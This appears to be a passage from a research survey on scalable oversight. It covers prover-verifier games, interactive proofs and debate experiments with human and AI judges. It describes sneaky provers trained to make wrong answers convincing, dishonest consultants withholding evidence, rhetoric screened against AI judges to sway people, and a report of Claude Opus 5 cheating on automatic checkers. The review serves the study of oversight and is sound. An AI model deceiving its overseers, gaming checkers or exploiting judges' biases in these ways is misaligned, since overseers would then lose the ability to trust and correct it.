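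More recent models show a similar tension, though a weak one. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two much weaker models the opening part of a strong model's reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. Across 12 openly available models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for how much its reasoning helped. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the four most accurate, ranked first, so a capable model doesn't have to be hard to follow. Nobody had trained these models against a verifier, and helping a weak model finish a problem is only indirectly related to helping it catch an error.

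### Rewriting a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and a second could turn its working into a readable justification. They thought this might also be safer, since training a model to make its working look good to a reader could teach it to hide its intentions there.

Kim and Lee train a solver for correctness and then freeze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator writes a convincing case for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the right answer because it would otherwise have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

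The faithful translator will sometimes have to defend a wrong answer. In the theory, its reward still depends on keeping that answer, so it becomes a second deceiver in those cases. In training, Kim and Lee reversed the reward for convincingness whenever the solver was wrong, which requires an answer key, so that the faithful translator would not learn to make errors persuasive.

In their theorem, the verifier again moves first. The players are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every correct translation, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. Unlike the helpful prover in the earlier theorem, the solver doesn't have to be right every time, as long as its correct answers can be distinguished from its wrong ones.

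Kim and Lee tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier. Both models are small and old by current standards. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the complete system 56.9%. A prover trained in their version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly have lost much accuracy. The ordinary game also did far worse here than in the OpenAI experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause of the worse result. They report that translations became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But they ran no human study, so it is unknown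 whether people find the translations easier to check. With this solver, people would need to catch errors in about 43% of the translations.

### Asking questions, and asking two provers

In all these games, the verifier reads a single message and decides. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), it can ask questions over several rounds. With ideal players, a verifier that receives one message from one prover can settle only problems in NP. Questioning that prover extends this to PSPACE, as open debate does. Questioning two provers that can't communicate extends it to NEXP, as cross-examination does.

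The two provers in this last version both try to get the verifier to accept, so they are not opponents. The verifier looks for inconsistencies between their answers, as in cross-examination.

Hammond and Adam-Day also found that the 2021 theory's match between equilibrium and a reliable verifier is guaranteed only under restrictive assumptions about the players' strategies. To fix this, they score the verifier on its worst case instead of its average. A verifier that errs on one program in 1,000 has an excellent average, but a deceiver who can choose the program can pick the one it gets wrong.

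The experiments tested several protocols on Python programs, with GPT-4o as prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini as verifier. Half of the programs were correct, and the other half contained a planted bug that typically changed about seven characters. Letting the verifier ask questions improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, whether there was one prover or two. With two provers, the verifier misjudged the smallest share of programs in all ten attempts, a rough measure of worst-case performance.

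The ranking varied with the training method and the task. When the researchers changed the training so that the true label sometimes replaced the verifier's guess, the verifier working alone became much more accurate, and debate did particularly well on the worst-case measure. In a separate test, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points and lines had the same structure, and only the protocol in which it questioned a single prover helped. The verifier could solve this task by picking a point in one network and asking for its match in the other, but this method was harder to learn with two provers. The theoretical advantage of a second prover has therefore not appeared consistently in practice.

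### Deceivers that the verifier hasn't met

Soundness in the theory of interactive proofs covers every possible deceptive prover, but a learned verifier is trained on examples from only a few. Kirchner and colleagues therefore require only that the verifier withstand provers from the same model family as the helpful one, and they tested it with a limited set of attacks. Their results support the narrower claim that, with each round, a deceptive prover about as capable as the helpful one needs more training to find a convincing error.

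A verifier trained against one kind of deceiver may still be fooled by another with a different aim. Kirchner and colleagues trained another set of verifiers against a prover that had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing them. These verifiers became harder for that kind of prover to fool, but their resistance to sneaky provers improved only in some cases.

A prover's greater strength is also a problem. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) used weaker models to find and repair faults in automatic checkers. Before the repairs, Claude Opus 5 had been able to cheat on 295 tasks. Afterwards, 201 of those tasks withstood three further attempts, but the model could still cheat on nearly a third.

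A developer can test a verifier against a stronger deceiver only if it has a model stronger than the one under supervision. The strongest available model can play the sneaky prover against a verifier meant for weaker models. But when the model under supervision is itself the strongest, the developer has to assume that the sneaky version of it tries as hard, and searches as well, as the model would if it were deceiving for its own reasons.

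The games also need questions with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the provers, whereas debate training can use the judge's verdict alone. *SPC* (2025) gets more labels from the available answers by labelling single steps. A model alters one step of a correct solution, and the altered step counts as wrong if another model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step but never from the altered one. This method still requires the final answer. For problems that nobody can solve, developers would have to hope that a verifier trained on easier ones still works, and Kirchner and colleagues tested only one kind of problem.

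A guarantee against all deceivers has to come from the task itself. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim. The random check of the conference schedule qualifies because its chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on how persuasive or capable the adviser is. A trained verifier may catch far more errors on average than the random check, but it has no known minimum chance of catching an error in an argument unlike any it has seen.

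## Human judges who cannot see the evidence

In several debate experiments, two parties read a story and argued about it, and a human judge who had not read it, or had only skimmed it, decided who was right. The judge had little to rely on except checking whether the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. This check takes no special knowledge, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the debater is.

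These experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and the strongest model that debated in them was GPT-4-Turbo. Later work has narrowed what they establish. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate clearly helped model judges only when it gave them access to hidden evidence, and that showing the judges the article directly worked better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage on these stories weakens when the judge can read them. Some of the gain therefore probably came from finding evidence rather than from checking claims better.

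### The QuALITY questions

All the experiments took their questions from one collection, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Its 22 writers read long articles, most of them science-fiction stories, and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Two groups of readers then tested each question: one read the whole article with no time limit, and the other had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. Writers earned a bonus when most of the timed readers got a question wrong and the untimed readers got it right.

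Those questions make up the "hard" half of the collection. New readers with the full text answered a sample of the questions, and their majority vote was right on 89.1% of the hard ones. For debates, researchers kept only the correct answer and one wrong option that readers had found tempting, so a random guess was right half the time.

### Two experiments with no gain

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. Each writer defended an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short excerpts from the story as support. The bonus for convincing a judge was five times as large when the answer was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers who could see the story for only 90 seconds.

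In the largest group of questions, judges with only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Adding both sides' excerpts raised this to 73.3%. Adding the arguments as well gave 71.7%, no improvement over the excerpts alone. Time pressure does not seem to explain this, because most judges answered before the 90 seconds ran out, and limits of 60 to 120 seconds made little difference in a pilot. Of the 91 judges who completed a survey, 21 said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Each additional excerpt for an answer raised the share of judges who chose it by about four percentage points.

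The two sides in this experiment did not respond to each other's arguments, so neither could expose the other's lies. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added replies in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, by paying writers to attack the earlier arguments. They kept the better-performing half of a pilot group as judges, 16 people in all, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and in a later round the researchers changed the payments to encourage this.

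| What judges saw besides the story | Payment scheme | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | Simple | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Excerpts, arguments and replies | Simple | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Excerpts | Encourages abstaining | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Excerpts, arguments and replies | Encourages abstaining | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Poor writing probably doesn't explain this. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies at more than 7 out of 10 on average, and found that at least 85% of the replies addressed the argument they were meant to answer.

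One of the debates shows how a reply can help. The question was what an alien ship was mainly concerned with. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The deceptive writer quoted the ship's machine saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argued that bounty hunters would typically want passengers undamaged. The reply quoted the machine saying that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. Both quotations were genuine, but a judge who saw only the first could easily have chosen the wrong answer.

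Both experiments used a demanding comparison, because judges who saw no arguments still had some time with the story and the excerpts that both sides had chosen. The experiments therefore measured what the parties' prose adds to their evidence, not what a debate adds for someone who has seen nothing. This is realistic because many overseers could look at all the evidence but don't have time to study it.

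### Skilled debaters and a patient judge

Michael and colleagues changed nearly every part of this design. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, and the same people served as debaters and judges on different stories. Debaters made their opening statements at the same time and then replied in turn. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge never saw the story but could read the debate for as long as necessary, question the debaters and ask for another round.

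The penalty for each extra round was small enough, at 0.05 points, that a judge who was 90% sure would find another round worthwhile if it raised their confidence to 92%. The researchers ranked the judges by average score and told them the right answer after every debate so they could learn from their mistakes.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
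| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When the experts were human, adding a second one raised judges' accuracy by ten percentage points. If debate and consultancy were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and the mix of participants changed in between. After they adjusted for who was judging, the difference was still barely significant.

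The debates were also more efficient, revealing 3.5% of the story on average, against 5.8% in the human consultancies. Judges came fairly close to the best possible accuracy, which the researchers estimated at about 92.5% because the debaters thought some of the official answers were doubtful or wrong.

The judges' scores are less encouraging. Judges averaged better than −1, the score for stopping at once with even odds, only in human debates. In the other three conditions, they were right at least 74% of the time but lost more points through false confidence and extra rounds than they gained. Judges' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average in human debates, compared with 17 in human consultancies. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. A judge who always says 99% and is right 88% of the time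 averages −0.81 before any penalty for rounds, while one who is right equally often but says 88% averages −0.53.

When GPT-4 was the expert, adding a second, opposing expert made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, which made consultancy unusually safe. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted.

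In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 84% of the time when people debated and 78% when GPT-4 did. In consultancy, they were right 74% of the time with human consultants and 80% with GPT-4. The paper concludes that judges become more accurate as debaters become more skilled, and less accurate as consultants do. But neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant, and people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill.

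### How the judges went wrong

The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, often more than one per session. Each condition had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so the percentages are based on small numbers.

In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges developed tactics for getting this evidence, such as asking the consultant to extend a quotation at a particular line or to quote from a part of the story nobody had mentioned. But when asked for evidence supporting the other answer, a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained none, and the judge could not tell this lie from the same reply by an honest consultant.

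In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The judges themselves missed a clear argument in 38% of these debates, followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater had encouraged in 29%, and stopped after a single round in 25%. Requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind would easily prevent early stopping. Careful judging mattered, since the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged.

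Michael and colleagues expect debate to improve with stronger parties, because honest debaters would overlook less evidence, and consultancy to get worse, because dishonest consultants would hide more. This is plausible, but it covers only some of the errors. Even a more skilled honest debater can't make a judge read a clearer argument, and a more skilled deceiver would also be better at finding a judge's false intuitions. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked.

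### Models selected for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and made the models more persuasive without training them. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, then picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Each debate lasted three rounds. Debaters could use up to 150 words per argument, and consultants up to 300.

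The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. They did not choose judges by accuracy, because an overseer of a superhuman system would have no answer key. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
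| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Model judges with the full text scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and having the text. For people, going from no help to consultancy raised accuracy more than going from consultancy to debate. However, the unaided people answered a separate set of 24 questions, so their 60% score is only a rough baseline. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because the judges answered the same 47 questions in both.

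These judges were slightly underconfident in debates. Verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. An overseer could use confidence to decide which answers need a closer look. Combining several people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%.

Human judges were exactly as accurate when they could comment or ask questions after each round of the debate as when they read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Michael and colleagues had found in pilots that debates without a participating judge could become confusing and repetitive. Perhaps a fixed three-round format avoids that problem, or an opponent already raises most of what a judge would ask.

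### More persuasive debaters and consultants

To study the effect of persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts each could choose from and whether it could revise them after criticism. They compared the debaters in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, using Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts how often one player will beat another. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. The difference between them, A, measures the truth advantage. When two copies of a debater meet, the formula predicts that

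honest party's win rate = 1/(1 + 10^(−A/400)).

The honest party's win rate is 50% when A is 0, 64% when A is 100 and 76% when A is 200. This win rate is also the judge's accuracy, because the judge is right whenever the honest party wins.

The truth advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters, and judges were more accurate when those models debated copies of themselves. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate, because the judges came closer to believing every consultant, which would give 50% accuracy. Selection also improved the defence of wrong answers more than the defence of correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had more room to improve at lying because they had been trained to be honest.

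These results are the early experiments' best support for the hope that debate improves as AI systems do. However, choosing the best of 16 drafts is a milder form of optimisation than training a model to win, Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect across a wider range of tasks, and most of the evidence comes from model judges. When Khan and colleagues showed people debates between weaker models, accuracy was lower than with GPT-4-Turbo, as expected. But two of those weaker debaters gave very similar results with people despite being 139 points apart in the ratings, so ratings from a model judge are an imperfect guide to what persuades a person.

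### Quotations that a judge can trust

The later experiments changed several things at once, so no single one shows why debate began to help. Michael and colleagues credit the open-ended format, in which a debater always has to expect another round where the opponent could expose a lie. But the second turn in Parrish and colleagues' experiment brought no improvement, and Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after only one or two rounds.

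Effort and skill probably mattered more. The first judges were online workers with 90 seconds per question, while the later ones had time and practice, and those in Michael and colleagues' study were also ranked. Competitive debaters may also be better than freelance writers at finding the weak point in an opponent's case. But the two-turn experiment found no gain even with selected judges, longer time limits and well-rated arguments.

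A better explanation is that the researchers counted the benefit of quotations differently. The quotations were genuine in all of these experiments. Parrish and colleagues gave them to every judge in their second experiment, including those who saw no arguments, so the baseline already included any benefit. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the unaided judge had no quotations, so their whole benefit counted as part of the gain from debate.

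Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately with a model judge. The judge was most accurate when the parties could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. This fits the results of the first experiment in 2022, where the excerpts helped but the prose did not. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

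A dishonest consultant can mislead a judge with accurate quotations by leaving out whatever contradicts its answer. Khan and colleagues found that judges had failed to extract key evidence in 74% of the consultancies they decided wrongly. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to supply that evidence. When judges decided debates wrongly, the most common cause was that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, which happened in 67% of those cases. So an opponent seems to help mainly by showing the judge the passage that the other side left out.

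Judges who cannot see the evidence need a way to verify quotations from it. Khan and colleagues used a program that compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled it as verified if the words matched. They acknowledge that without such a tool, a deceptive party could invent a different story in which its answer is true, and the judge could not detect this. Even with the labels, model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite being instructed to distrust them.

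Quotations also can't settle every question. In 26% of the debates that ended in the wrong answer, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting. For example, no line in the story about the alien ship states that it contains no bounty hunters, so an honest party has to find a passage that makes them implausible. In other fields, a program's output or an experiment's result might serve the same purpose as a quotation. Where no such check exists, these experiments offer little reason to expect that debate will work.

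### A gap between equals

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the same people served as judges and debaters, so a judge could normally understand the decisive sentence from the story once somebody quoted it. The design therefore largely assumes that the judge will recognise an error once somebody points it out, which is one of the two things debate requires. It mainly tests the other, whether the honest party will find the error and show it to the judge.

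A judge that is really less capable than the debaters may not recognise the error. Khan and colleagues ran some tests with no hidden text, having GPT-4 debate general-knowledge and reasoning questions before the weaker Claude 2. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected the judge was too weak to weigh the arguments, and recommended trying again with later models.

The experiments are more informative about an AI system that has simply read more than its overseer, such as one that has searched a company's records or a large collection of code. Judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing a few per cent of each story, which suggests that an overseer may not need to read most of the material. Michael and colleagues warn that this may not hold for knowledge that comes from very many examples, such as an expert's intuition, because a few quotations may not convey it. They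 saw no serious problem with obfuscated arguments. This is unsurprising, because most disputes about a short story can be settled by quoting a sentence from it, and it is only weak evidence about disputes that a quotation can't settle.

The judges also started out unusually neutral because the questions were about fiction. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. People who judge real scientific or political questions often begin with an opinion, which may be wrong. Carro and colleagues tested such judges in 2026 without hiding any text from them. Debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy did not improve it.

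## Human judges with prior beliefs and biases

A judge's prior opinion does most harm to oversight when it is wrong and many other judges share it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in the human judgements used to train AI models. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision and argue that researchers have studied it far too little.

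Systematic errors do more harm than random ones because they don't cancel out. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance of judging a claim correctly to 40%, a majority vote of 101 independent judges will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding more judges makes the result worse. Training also reinforces arguments that rely on the misconception, because they keep winning, whereas an argument that won because of a random error will usually fail next time.

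### Mainstream and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject that strongly divides people. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They recruited 68 of 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics.

Each judge gave an opinion on a claim, took part in a three-round exchange with GPT-4o, and then gave a final opinion. The exchange was either a consultancy or a debate, in which the judge could question either of two copies of the model. In both conditions, the models could cite reference sources. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

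| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned that answer in about 60% of sessions and sceptics in about 39%. The difference in debate's advantage between the groups is uncertain, since it was not significant (p = 0.13) in a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person.

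The sceptics began only about two points less accurate than the mainstream judges in the debate sessions, so their general views about COVID-19 didn't mislead them much on these claims. Many claims concerned details that people in either camp could get wrong, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The experiment is good evidence that debate can help people from opposed camps about equally, but a weaker test of whether it can help people whose beliefs favour the wrong answer.

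Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though still not very good. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Someone who gave every debate verdict a 70% chance of being right would have scored 0.21, so the judges' confidence did little to distinguish their right verdicts from their wrong ones.

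### Correcting a false belief

Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that a false general belief would favour a wrong specific answer. One of their ten topics was supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable one is likely to reject the true statement that a US ban in the 1970s constrained an existing market for supersonic passenger flights. The false alternative was that the US government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The debater assigned to this answer had to argue consistently that reliable supersonic flight did not exist.

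The researchers recruited people online and, in each condition, kept the number with true general beliefs roughly equal to the number with false ones. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Judges in the main debate condition | Number | Right before | Right after | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained |
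|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True general belief | 47 | 29 | 33 | 2 | 6 |
| False general belief | 45 | 9 | 20 | 2 | 13 |
| All | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 4 | 19 |

The improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Of the 80 consultancy judges, 18 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one and 16 did the reverse, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among debate judges.

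The low starting accuracy of 41.3% makes the gain from debate look larger than it might otherwise be. It is below the 50% expected from guessing because the experiment deliberately included many people with false beliefs and gave them a plausible wrong answer. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but it would also have risen towards 50% if the debate had only made them unsure enough to guess. Such confusion would have lowered accuracy among people with true beliefs. Their accuracy rose instead, though only four more of them answered correctly.

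The final accuracy is also less impressive than the gain. The debate group reached 53 correct verdicts out of 92, and coin flips would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The consultancy group started ten points higher, partly because fewer of its members held the false general belief, and ended nine points lower. Chance could easily produce a nine-point difference between groups of this size. The better evidence for debate is that it corrected 19 people and misled four.

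Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief would carry over to a related question. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same topic. For example, after the debate on the supersonic ban, people might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 50.6% of the time on the debated question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the new question afterwards, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers because accuracy was almost the same as in the main debate condition, but the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so a larger study would be needed to confirm this.

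Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy in this experiment than in the one on COVID-19. In a pool of debate judges, just over a quarter reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These judges were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole pool. An overseer who relied only on their verdicts would still accept a wrong answer one time in four.

### Rhetoric on either side

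A skilled deceiver could also exploit the way people respond to an argument's style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. One AI debater accused the true culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of the original mystery had most often suspected. Both had to stick to the facts of the story, and the judges knew the case only from the debate.

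The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four manipulations:

- **Anchoring** placed certain information early, so that it would dominate later judgement.
- **Verbosity** made the argument longer and added another supporting reason.
- **Fallacies** introduced faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon** replaced plain words with technical or legal ones.

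The experimenters applied each manipulation sometimes to the honest side and sometimes to the deceptive side, and left the other side's words unchanged. There were 64 manipulated debates and four ordinary ones. The analysis covered 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit correctly.

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues used a logistic model in which α is the judges' usual leaning towards the side that speaks first and β is the strength of the manipulation. The shift is

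Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)],

where σ turns a score into a probability. This is half the difference between the first side's chance of winning when it uses the manipulation and its chance when its opponent does. The estimate was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In an otherwise even debate, a side would therefore win about 59% of the time if it used the manipulation and 41% if its opponent did.

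The estimated effects of the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. The evidence for an effect comes from the four taken together, since none was statistically significant by itself. The results also don't show whether one worked better than another.

Before any person saw a rewritten debate, six language models judged it, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. If a debate failed, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric selected for its influence on AI judges, and ordinary jargon or long-windedness might sway people less. The selection also makes the result more worrying for oversight, because a deceptive system could screen its arguments in the same way without human test subjects. Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to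 use, so the study doesn't show that models would learn them in training.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but it may only mean that two of the mysteries were easier, because the honest side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two. If the two groups of judges were about the same size, overall accuracy was only slightly better than guessing.

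About 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate correctly said afterwards which side had used the manipulation. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Warning judges about manipulation might therefore help, but the researchers asked about it only after the verdict, and judges may have been more inclined to find fault with the style of a side they had already rejected. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Nobody has tested whether telling judges to focus on such evidence would make them more accurate.

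### When the judge knows what the model thinks

In debate, the judge is not told which answer the model would give if asked directly. In practice, an overseer may already know or be able to guess that answer, and may trust the model because it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this knowledge affects people trying to check a model.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues, found that people who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This looked like successful oversight, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that people's questioning strategies had contributed. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual exam questions and found that longer ones tended to end in worse answers. People sent an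 average of 4.5 messages when they got the question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

In the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues propose that many people followed a simple rule: answer the question if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. Suppose the model is right on 75% of questions, and a person knows the answers to 20% of them, spread evenly over the model's successes and failures. The combined accuracy is

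0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80.

The pair beats the model by five points, although the person catches no errors in the 80% of questions that needed oversight. If the model improves to 99%, the same rule gives 99.2%, an advantage of only 0.2 points. The reanalysis can't prove that people followed this rule, because harder questions might also produce longer conversations. But the pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, where people had little chance of knowing the answer beforehand.

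Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Few participants could answer them unaided. Both experiments used OpenAI models from 2023, which were much weaker than current ones. The 2023 models' direct answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after an open conversation with GPT-3.5. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers beforehand, a debate with a single turn and no replies. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, and neither group beat the model. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model, and those who read them did better on the questions it had got wrong. This is what an overseer would want, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the overall difference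 in accuracy was not significant. The arguments also made people's confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

People found the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave them the right answer during the conversation. In 40, they drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together by questioning the model in different ways, or both. Questioning a model can expose errors, but it clearly did so in only these 40 cases, about a fifth of those in which the model was wrong.

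The second experiment gave people much more time. The 106 participants, freelancers in Britain, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that such answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the participants also received questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

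Participants with this guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. They spent about 1,700 hours on research in total but were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer. Research made them more confident in the model's answer when it was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. Many wrote that they found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support for its answer. One participant wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

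Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The difficulty of the research may explain part of it. Domain experts thought only 39% of the model's suggested questions would help a non-expert find its mistake, and some of those would have taken a long time to answer. No group did the research without first seeing the model's answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the answer from the difficulty of finding evidence against it.

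These experiments didn't test a full debate with replies, but they suggest comparing debate with simply trusting a model that is usually right, which is a harder baseline to beat than consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten that baseline with human judges and a leading model.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also tried to imitate opinionated people with AI judges by giving GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the assigned profile and 77.3% if they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a profile 69.8%. To see whether their results extended beyond COVID-19, the researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

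An AI judge with a profile agreed with the human judge of the same debate about 66% of the time, compared with about 61% expected for two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors. The profiles may have improved the model's judgement, but they reproduced little of how particular people judge, so such simulations are a poor substitute for testing debate on people.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, which left debate less room to help. They were also far more accurate than the human judges, whose accuracy rose only to 57.6% after debate.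 The paper's title contrasts humans who correct their judgements with weaker AI models that don't, but this contrast refers to improvement rather than accuracy.

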